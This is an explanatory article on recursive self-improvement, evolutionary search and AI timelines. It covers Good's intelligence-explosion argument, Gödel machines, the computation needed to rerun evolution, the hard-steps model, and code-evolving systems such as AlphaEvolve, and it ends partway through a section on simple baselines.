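# Recursive self-improvement and evolutionary search as routes to superintelligence, and the uncertainty of AI timelines

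## What evolutionary search, self-improvement and AI timelines are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself in ways that make it better at producing further improvements. Evolutionary search finds good designs by keeping a population of candidates, varying and scoring them, and breeding from those that score well. Some researchers expect one or both of these to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. Others expect real but gradual gains. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach such milestones, and informed people's timelines differ by decades.

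### Good's argument

The classic case for an explosive outcome dates from 1965 (some scholars cite the paper under the following year). The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
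3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn.
5. Therefore, once such a machine exists, an "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 relies on a small inference that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out in *The Singularity*. People designed the first such machine, and it is better at design than they are. It can therefore produce something better than the best that people can produce, and hence something better than itself.

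Chalmers also restated the argument with three levels of ability and a rough timescale. In this version, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long", by which he means within centuries. "Soon after", within decades, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", his term for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to create them. Both versions of the argument assume that intelligence is a single thing that an observer could measure and compare across systems. Chalmers acknowledges this assumption and adopts it provisionally.

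The larger gap in Good's argument is that its premises don't determine the pace of improvement. If the first machine beats its designers by 10 points on some scale of intelligence, its successor adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and so on, then every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but the total gain never passes 20 points. The premises are also consistent with each generation of machines making the next twice as fast. If each doubling takes two years of the designers' own working time, successive doublings take two calendar years, one year, six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers credits this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and grants that physics would stop it well before infinity.

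In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that intelligence would grow fast enough for long enough to support the hypothesis. By his arithmetic, intelligence that grew 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20.

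### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Good's argument leaves open how a machine would find a better design. One way is to use an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't require any understanding of the design.

A simple example is finding the string of six binary digits with the most 1s, which a person can do at a glance. The algorithm has no access to this rule and relies on an evaluator, the test or scoring function that determines which candidates count as better. Here the evaluator counts the 1s. The starting population is four random strings.

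| Candidate | String | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 010010 | 2 |
| B | 110100 | 3 |
| C | 001000 | 1 |
| D | 011011 | 4 |

Selection keeps the two best scorers, B and D, as parents. Variation then makes two children by cutting each parent in the middle and swapping the second halves, which gives 110011 and 011100. Next, the algorithm flips one random digit in each child. In this example, it flips the third digit of the first child, giving 111011, and the second digit of the other, giving 001100. The evaluator scores the children at 5 and 2.

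The new population is B, D and the two children. Its best score has risen from 4 to 5 and its average from 2.5 to 3.5. One child scored lower than both its parents, and the next round of selection will drop it. If a later flip changes the fourth digit of 111011 to 1, the search ends.

In practical applications, the string might encode a delivery schedule or a computer program, and the evaluator might be a simulator or a set of tests. The loop is the same, and it still depends on the evaluator. If the scoring rule in the example had mistakenly rewarded a final 0, the population would have evolved towards 111110 just as readily.

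Gradient training, the method behind today's large neural networks, instead keeps one model and repeatedly adjusts it, using calculus rather than guesswork to choose the direction. Suppose the model is a single number $w$ and its error is $(w-3)^2$. At $w = 0$ the slope of the error is $2(w-3) = -6$, so raising $w$ lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ moves to 0.6. There the slope is $-4.8$, and the next step raises $w$ to 1.08. Over the two steps, the error falls from 9 to 5.76 and then to about 3.69. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers at once in the same way.

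The slope makes this efficient, but it exists only where the error changes smoothly as the numbers change. Program code doesn't provide such a slope, because altering one character may do nothing or may break everything. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each variant, but it wastes a great many trials. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, combine the two methods. A language model, itself produced by gradient training, proposes variants of a program, and an evolutionary loop scores and selects them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites both systems as evidence that such a search can discover new algorithms and mathematical constructions.

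### What counts as self-improvement

The procedure that improved the six-digit strings did not itself improve, since it cut, swapped and flipped them in the same way in every generation. Much confusion about self-improving AI comes from overlooking the difference between improving a product and improving the procedure that produces it. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has recently become very popular. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counted 173 papers on the preprint server arXiv with the phrase or a variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. Of these, 153 dated from 2026, including 55 from the first seventeen days of October.

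In its weakest sense, self-improvement means that a system gets better at a task. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. Its engineers had fixed the learning method beforehand, and playing did not change it.

A system may also edit its own code, and the effect depends on which code it changes. A chess program that improves its endgame routine, for example, will play better endgames but be no better at rewriting routines.

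Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense requires edits that make the system better at making edits. The toy example can show this if each string gets a seventh symbol, a number from 1 to 6 that sets how many of its six digits the algorithm flips in its offspring, and that number can mutate too. Starting from 000000, flipping three digits at once gains three points. At 111011, flipping three can never reach the answer, but flipping one reaches it one time in six. The evaluator never scores the seventh symbol, so a good setting spreads only because strings that carry it leave better descendants. A change to that symbol therefore alters how the next improvement comes about, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursion by whether a change does this.

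*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the strict sense to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s distinguished growth in a system's capacity to improve from growth in its performance. The toy also shows that self-improvement in the strict sense need not continue. Once the seventh symbol has a good value, the improver cannot get any better, and the recursion stops. An explosion would need an improver with a lot of room to improve, and gains that do not shrink too quickly.

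There is little evidence so far of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursion. They conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. They find no demonstration of self-improvement that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates.

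The "self" in recursive self-improvement can be more than a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. A company whose models help build better models would qualify, provided the improvements in one cycle increase its capacity to make improvements in the next. Greater use of AI in the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

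The self-improvement loop does not have to run through code. Genewein and colleagues describe three channels, each with a counterpart in human history. AI systems can produce better designs for their successors, including chips and learning algorithms, as genetic evolution does. They can leave behind data, proofs and tools that save later systems effort, as culture does. They can also specialise and divide labour, which frees resources for further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues think the second channel is plausibly already at work, because current models use extra computation to reason and developers can train the next model on the results.

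### The Gödel machine

The strictest version of a self-improving system exists only in theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher. Built into the code is a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. A typical utility function is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

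$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ an average over the ways the environment might behave.

While the problem solver works, the proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a proof about it. When a proof shows that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is, the search stops and the machine executes the rewrite. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher too, which makes the design recursive in the strict sense.

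Schmidhuber's main theorem is that such a rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. This is because the alternative, leaving the software as it is, includes continuing the search and making any better rewrite it might find later. A proof that switching now beats not switching therefore also shows that waiting for something better is not worthwhile. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the change is provably good by the old one's standards.

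Nobody has built a working Gödel machine in this full form. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the obstacle people tend to mention first, is probably the lesser difficulty. Any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine will miss some useful rewrites, but Schmidhuber notes that it could still benefit from the ones it can prove useful.

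In practice, useful proofs are hard to find. An engineer who suspects that a new training method will yield a better language model can test it against the old one. A Gödel machine would instead need a proof of the outcome beforehand, derived from axioms about the chips, the code and the world the model will meet. No one knows how to write such axioms for a system like this, let alone complete the proof. The search is also extremely slow at the outset. The first proof searcher is a variant of universal search, a method whose running time grows at the best possible rate but carries constant factors that Schmidhuber puts at typically far more than $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite itself to remove this slowdown, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow searcher. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the open question of which theorems to supply in advance so that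 a practical machine could get started.

Later designs no longer require proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that modifies its own code, tests each modification and keeps an archive of varied versions.

### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ on exactly how capable it must be. Genewein and colleagues define it as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system would already be superhuman at many of these tasks, because current models already are. A system that excels in only one domain, like the Go program AlphaGo, does not count.

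Chalmers measures superintelligence against the single most intelligent human. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to take at most about a tenth of the time. A machine could meet Chalmers's standard long before it met the second one.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50 percent chance of having arrived. But two forecasters may share a median of 2040 while one gives a 5 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and the other gives 30 percent. That difference matters more than the median to anyone who must prepare for an early arrival. In 2010, Chalmers gave two points on his distribution. He would be surprised to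 see human-level AI within three decades, and he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

AI timeline forecasts can't be compared by date alone, because they may predict different milestones. Chalmers lists four predictions by earlier writers, each about a different event. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021 (a forecast he later dropped), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

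Current forecasts mix up three questions: when AGI will arrive, when AI will automate AI research, and when superintelligence will arrive. The automation of AI research could come before AGI. Much of that research is programming, mathematics and experiments on computers, and a system might master these while remaining poor at other cognitive work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found broad agreement that AI agents would become more capable at coding and mathematics, and eventually at AI development. AGI could also come first, for example if it means a system at the median human level, since the median human is not a competent AI researcher.

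"Automate" can be defined loosely or strictly. Field and colleagues told their interviewees to think of systems that contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier models. They adapted this from a stricter definition by the researcher Daniel Eth, which requires systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Someone could reasonably believe that AI systems already meet the looser definition but are many years from meeting the stricter one.

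Superintelligence does not follow automatically from either of the other milestones. Genewein and colleagues think a self-improvement loop might stall, for instance because evaluation methods cannot keep up with the systems being evaluated. They also describe routes to superintelligence that do not depend on such a loop, including scaling alone and large collectives of cooperating AI systems.

The interval between AGI and superintelligence thus needs a separate forecast. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years and a 90 percent chance within 100. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of human-level machine intelligence. These figures are a decade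 old and are weak evidence of present opinion, but someone who believed in Good's explosion could have accepted the dates for human-level machines and rejected the 10 percent as too low.

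## The argument that evolution shows superintelligence can be reached by search

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people, so it doesn't show that anyone could build one. Evolution is often cited as a reason to think someone could. Natural selection turned simple nervous systems into human brains through much the same loop of variation and selection that improved the six-digit strings, and the process required no understanding of brains. Engineers have foresight and fast computers, so it seems that they should be able to do the same in far less time.

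### From evolved intelligence to superintelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument in 1976 with an analogy to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought evolved intelligence should give people similar confidence about thinking machines. Chalmers put the argument into premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
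2. If evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Someone could object that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate. Chalmers thinks the argument still makes a prima facie case. He also concedes that every approach to AI up to 2010, including artificial evolution, had led to optimism and then disappointment.

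This conclusion covers only human-level intelligence. To go further, Chalmers relies on an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, since parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. An evolutionary algorithm probably is, because its designers can improve it and run it for longer. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument because evolution has produced nothing far above the human level to show that superintelligence is possible. Human brains may also be at a local peak, from which there is no easy path to greater intelligence. Chalmers finds that possibility implausible but doesn't rule it out.

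*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two claims that people use evolution to support. The first is that intelligence can't be an extremely difficult problem, since a blind process solved it, so engineers will probably solve it too by some method. This depends on optimism about engineers that must have some other basis, and a person with enough of that optimism wouldn't need evolution as evidence. The second claim, which anyone can check with some arithmetic, is that engineers will be able to rerun evolution itself on computers fast enough to match all the relevant selection that took place in nature.

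### The cost of rerunning evolution

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that could multiply the growth rate of the world economy. One of her six reference points, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that animal brains have performed since the first neurons. She measures computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

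Animals split off from other complex life about 600 million years ago, or about $2 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, which Cotra rounds to $10^{16}$. For the typical ancestor over this period she takes something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. About $10^{21}$ nematodes are alive at any time. The total is then:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

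Including large brains hardly changes the result. Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ operations per second each come to $7 \times 10^{24}$, slightly less than the worms' $10^{25}$, and the human population was far smaller for almost all of its history.

Shulman and Bostrom start from the number of neurons instead of the number of worms. They multiply $10^{19}$ insects by the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly and add a factor of ten for all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons. They estimate that a computer would need to perform between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second to simulate a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year. Bostrom repeated this range in *Superintelligence* (2014). Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, so to compare the two we multiply the range by the $3 \times 10^7$ seconds in a year. This gives $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$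 operations, a range that includes Cotra's $10^{41}$.

The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how much detail a simulated neuron needs. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take thousands of times more still. Models that treat groups of neurons together might take 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations per neuron than the simple one. On these inputs, the bottom of the range looks too low. Even at one operation per neuron per second, the computer would need to run at $10^{34}$ operations per second, not $10^{31}$. With that correction, the smallest rerun takes $3 \times 10^{41}$ operations, almost the same as Cotra's figure. A much larger figure is right only if intelligence depends on fine detail inside neurons.

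### When that much computation might be available

Take $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations as a rough estimate for the largest training run so far, and suppose that the largest run grows fivefold each year. Cotra's figure is $2 \times 10^{14}$ times bigger, so the wait is:

$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 10^{14})}{\ln 5} \approx 20.5\ \text{years}$$

If the growth were threefold, the wait would be 30 years, and if it were twofold, 48.

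Growth this fast is very unlikely to last for 20 years, because much of it comes from spending more money rather than from better chips. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that commodity computers improve by a factor of ten every 6.7 years. That is a factor of about 1,100 over 20.5 years, so developers would have to make up the remaining factor of nearly 200 billion by buying more chips or running them longer. If the first run cost \$100 million, the last would cost about \$18 quintillion, or more than 100,000 times the annual output of the world economy. Even if chips improved a thousand times more than this, the last run would still cost more than a hundred times annual world output.

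However, the requirement may be much smaller than $10^{41}$. Cotra meant the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, and she thought there was about a 10 percent chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than that. She could see a case for 25 percent but not for 50. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, she gave the evolution anchor 10 percent of the weight in her overall forecast.

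Her main reason was that machine learning was already far more efficient than evolution on some tasks. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. On Cotra's estimate, the world's animals perform that many in less than a second. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. This is good evidence that some abilities can be produced with far less computation than evolution used, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, which AlphaStar didn't have.

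### Wasted selection and the price of an environment

An engineered search should also need less computation than evolution did because natural selection favored surviving offspring, rather than intelligence as such. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites, drove much of the selection. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste by selecting directly for reasoning, with tests that get harder in small steps.

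Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed. Shulman and Bostrom agree that the savings could be large but can't find any basis for estimating them. They write that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), for all anyone knows. Within that range, the search could be either a project for the near future or one that no foreseeable computer could complete.

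The language models in systems such as AlphaEvolve also reduce the number of trials needed, but they learned from text that people wrote, so their success isn't evidence of what a blind search could find.

Both estimates count only the computation inside brains, but evolving animals also need a world to act in, with food, predators and physics. Simulating that world would raise the total. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects proposals for how much it would add. A thermodynamic estimate for the whole Earth by the researcher Ege Erdil raises the total to $10^{45}$ operations, and a simulation of every molecule raises it to $10^{60}$. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would have to live at the speed of real animals, and Shulman and Bostrom note that the search might then take millions of years.

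The molecular figure is probably irrelevant. The best environment for evolving abstract reasoning is unlikely to need a detailed copy of the early Earth, and AI programs already learn in very simple worlds such as board games and formal mathematics. But nobody has shown that evolution alone can produce general intelligence in a simple world. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument based on rerunning evolution probably fails because it would take too much computation, and they put more trust in the looser claim that intelligence can't be extremely hard to find.

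### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. The fact that it happened on Earth doesn't prove this, because of an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in $10^{1000}$, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors, since the other planets have nobody to look. If intelligence is that rare, an engineer who reran evolution once, even at full scale, would almost certainly fail to produce it.

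How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people do, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people learns that her room is among the first ten and must estimate the probability that the coin landed heads.

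Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. Before seeing her room number, she gives heads and tails equal odds. A number from 1 to 10 is certain under heads but has only a 1 percent chance under tails, so seeing one should raise her probability for heads to 100/101. If she also accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is evidence that there are many people, so she starts out favouring tails by 100 to 1, and the room number brings her back to even odds.

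The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would then be in our position. In the example above, it multiplies the odds by $10^{1000}$, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary. Many people will distrust such a convenient conclusion. The same rule also makes a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like her, provided she initially gave that idea a nonzero probability.

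The Self-Sampling Assumption gives no such boost. If an observer is treated as a random draw from all evolved intelligent beings, every possible draw finds that intelligence evolved, so the finding is no evidence either way. But selection effects guarantee only the steps that led to the observer, not that a trait evolved twice or in animals outside the observer's ancestry, so these cases can show what evolution does without special luck.

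The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect their food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Evolution therefore seems able to get from a worm's nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck, at least on a planet like Earth.

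This evidence doesn't show that the earliest or the latest steps toward human intelligence were easy. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible, much as the eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all use light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. And no other living species has reached the human level. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or the step up from apes, crows and octopuses is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't settle which is true, because the first such species may take over the niche and prevent others from evolving.

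### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs in detail an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Carter noted that the Earth was about 5 billion years old when people appeared, while the Sun would last for about 10 billion. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a star lasts, observers should find themselves on a young planet. If it typically took much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would tend to do so late. Carter concluded that intelligence is rare, because its evolution required at least one "hard step", an event whose average waiting time is long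 compared with the time available.

The economist Robin Hanson explains the model with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and some of the locks would take 10 or 100 hours on average. Among people who succeed, the hard locks all appear to take about the same time, a fraction of an hour each. Successful planets should likewise show hard steps spread fairly evenly through their history, however hard each step is.

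Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of step $m$ out of $n$ on a planet that stays habitable for a period $t_h$:

$$\langle t_m \rangle = \frac{m}{n+1}\, t_h$$

Humans, the last step, appeared after 4.5 billion years. With Carter's value of 10 billion years for $t_h$, the best fit is a single hard step. Later studies of the Earth's climate suggest that the planet will stay habitable for only 5 or 6 billion years in total, for which Watson estimates between 3 and 6 hard steps.

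The number of hard steps can't be very large. Among planets that complete all $n$ steps in time, the share that do so within the first 80 percent of the habitable period is $0.8^n$. For seven steps this is 21 percent, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom cite from Hanson. For a hundred steps it is about 2 in 10 billion. So luck may have helped our ancestors through a handful of hard steps, but ordinary selection must account for the rest of their evolution. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

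The implications for AI depend on which steps were hard. Watson's best candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and, less certainly, the complex cells that make up plants and animals. He also argues that the atmosphere and climate took hundreds of millions of years to respond to such events. Including these delays in the model leads him to estimate only two or three hard steps. Building AI doesn't require reinventing photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis took extreme luck to evolve, that would make alien civilizations rare without making AI any harder to build.

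Mills and colleagues (2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that humans evolved late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable, first for complex cells, then for animals and eventually for humans. If so, much of evolution's running time was a wait for the right conditions rather than a search for a design, and is little evidence of how much searching an engineer would have to do.

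The critics also dispute the evidence that the candidate steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step long ago and died out without a trace. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, a group of amoebas that independently acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, any surviving fossils would almost certainly not reveal a second origin. A successful first lineage may also take the resources that a later one would need, so a step can look unique without being improbable.

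Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Watson defends the model partly by arguing that it explains why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. The part of this disagreement most relevant to AI concerns the last step, from ape-like to human intelligence. Carter suggested a final breakthrough in the brain as one of his hard steps, and every list of candidates that Mills and colleagues surveyed includes the origin of our species. They doubt that this was a hard step, because tool use, problem-solving and social learning all exist in other animals, and because other human-like species may have been evolving in the same direction until ours displaced them.

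## AI agents that evolve their own code

Rerunning evolution blindly seems to require far too much computation, so the researchers who expect a search to produce superintelligence want one that generates more promising candidates. In most of their recent systems, the candidates are computer programs written by a language model as variants of earlier ones. Some of these systems search for algorithms that people can use elsewhere. Others search for better versions of the agent that runs the search, which is closer to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

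### The case for open-ended search

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed building "AI-generating algorithms". He observed that most AI researchers look for the components of intelligence one by one and leave it to others to fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would search jointly for the design of the neural network, the learning algorithm that trains it and the environments in which it learns. Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones.

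He also thinks the search should be open-ended, keeping varied and novel candidates as starting points and not only the best scorer so far. Much of the reasoning comes from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who argued that a search aimed straight at an ambitious goal tends to get stuck, because the steps that lead there often don't resemble the goal. For example, a patron in 1850 who paid only for work on faster calculating machines would not have funded the research on electricity that later made electronic computers possible.

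Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who led research on open-endedness at Google DeepMind, are among the co-founders of Recursive Superintelligence, which came out of stealth in May 2026 with \$650 million in funding and a \$4.65 billion valuation. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with \$650 million*, the company said in its launch statement that AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms is the fastest path to superintelligence.

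*Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by GV, one of the investors, describes the core idea as "AI is code, and now AI can code". This is only partly true of a language model, which consists mostly of numbers set by gradient training. An agent can rewrite the code around a model and test the result fairly quickly, but producing a new model takes a long and costly training run.

Richard Socher, the company's chief executive, thinks recursive self-improvement requires an AI to come up with ideas, implement them and validate them without people, according to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*. He doesn't think one AI improving another is enough. Clune told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, that he gives self-improving AI about a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and 50 percent within five.

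### How a language model supplies the variation

Random changes like the digit flips in the string example usually break a program. A language model trained on a lot of code can instead read a program, guess why it scores badly, and write a change that will probably run.

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator is easy to write, since it only has to check that the circles fit and add up the radii. A simple starting program might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows of five and a tiny one in a gap, for a total of 2.541. A language model might replace the fixed rows with code that moves the centres a little at a time and keeps any move that allows larger circles. Search systems have reached about 2.636.

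Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, the first well-known system of this kind, in 2023. It evolved one function at a time, and its best-known result was on a problem about how many points fit in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, credit FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve with establishing the approach. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can evolve whole codebases. It works as follows:

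1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database and builds a prompt around it. In a similar system described in *Progress over Points* (2025), the prompt also contains some of the top-scoring programs and some randomly chosen others, each with its scores.
3. A language model replies with edits, each of which names a passage of the parent program and gives its replacement.
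4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, where it may become a parent in a later round. In *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which uses the same kind of loop, a full database ranks its programs by score or diversity and deletes some of them.

AlphaEvolve uses two of Google's Gemini models for step 3. The faster one produces many ideas, and the stronger one produces fewer but better ones.

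If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two standard ways to prevent this. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and only occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program can survive even if a long one scores higher.

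### What AlphaEvolve has found

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. According to the company's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system matched the best known solution in roughly 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49.

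AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise go unused. It removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the change into a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers regularly used the system when designing the next generation of these chips. Google, which makes AlphaEvolve, is the source of all these results, and it doesn't say how much faster the chips became.

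AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A kernel is a small piece of code that does one heavy calculation over and over. This is the result closest to self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so AI is making its own successors faster to train.

The loop is weak, however. If the kernel now does 23 percent more work per second, it takes about 19 percent less time, so a 1 percent saving overall implies that it took up only about 5 percent of training time. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would save only about 5 percent. The 1 percent saving is also small compared with other sources of progress. If developers make their largest training runs five times bigger each year, those runs grow by 1 percent in a little over two days.

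For the loop to accelerate, each saving would have to help produce a larger one. Google could use the saved 1 percent of training time to train the next model for longer, but that model would be only very slightly better, and there is no particular reason to expect it to make a bigger discovery. If every round saved another 1 percent, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. The loop also depends on people, since AlphaEvolve's users supply the problem and the evaluator, and Google decides which results to deploy.

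### How much the evolutionary search contributes

These results show that people, language models and evaluators can make discoveries together, but they don't show that evolution is responsible. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs the model builds on.

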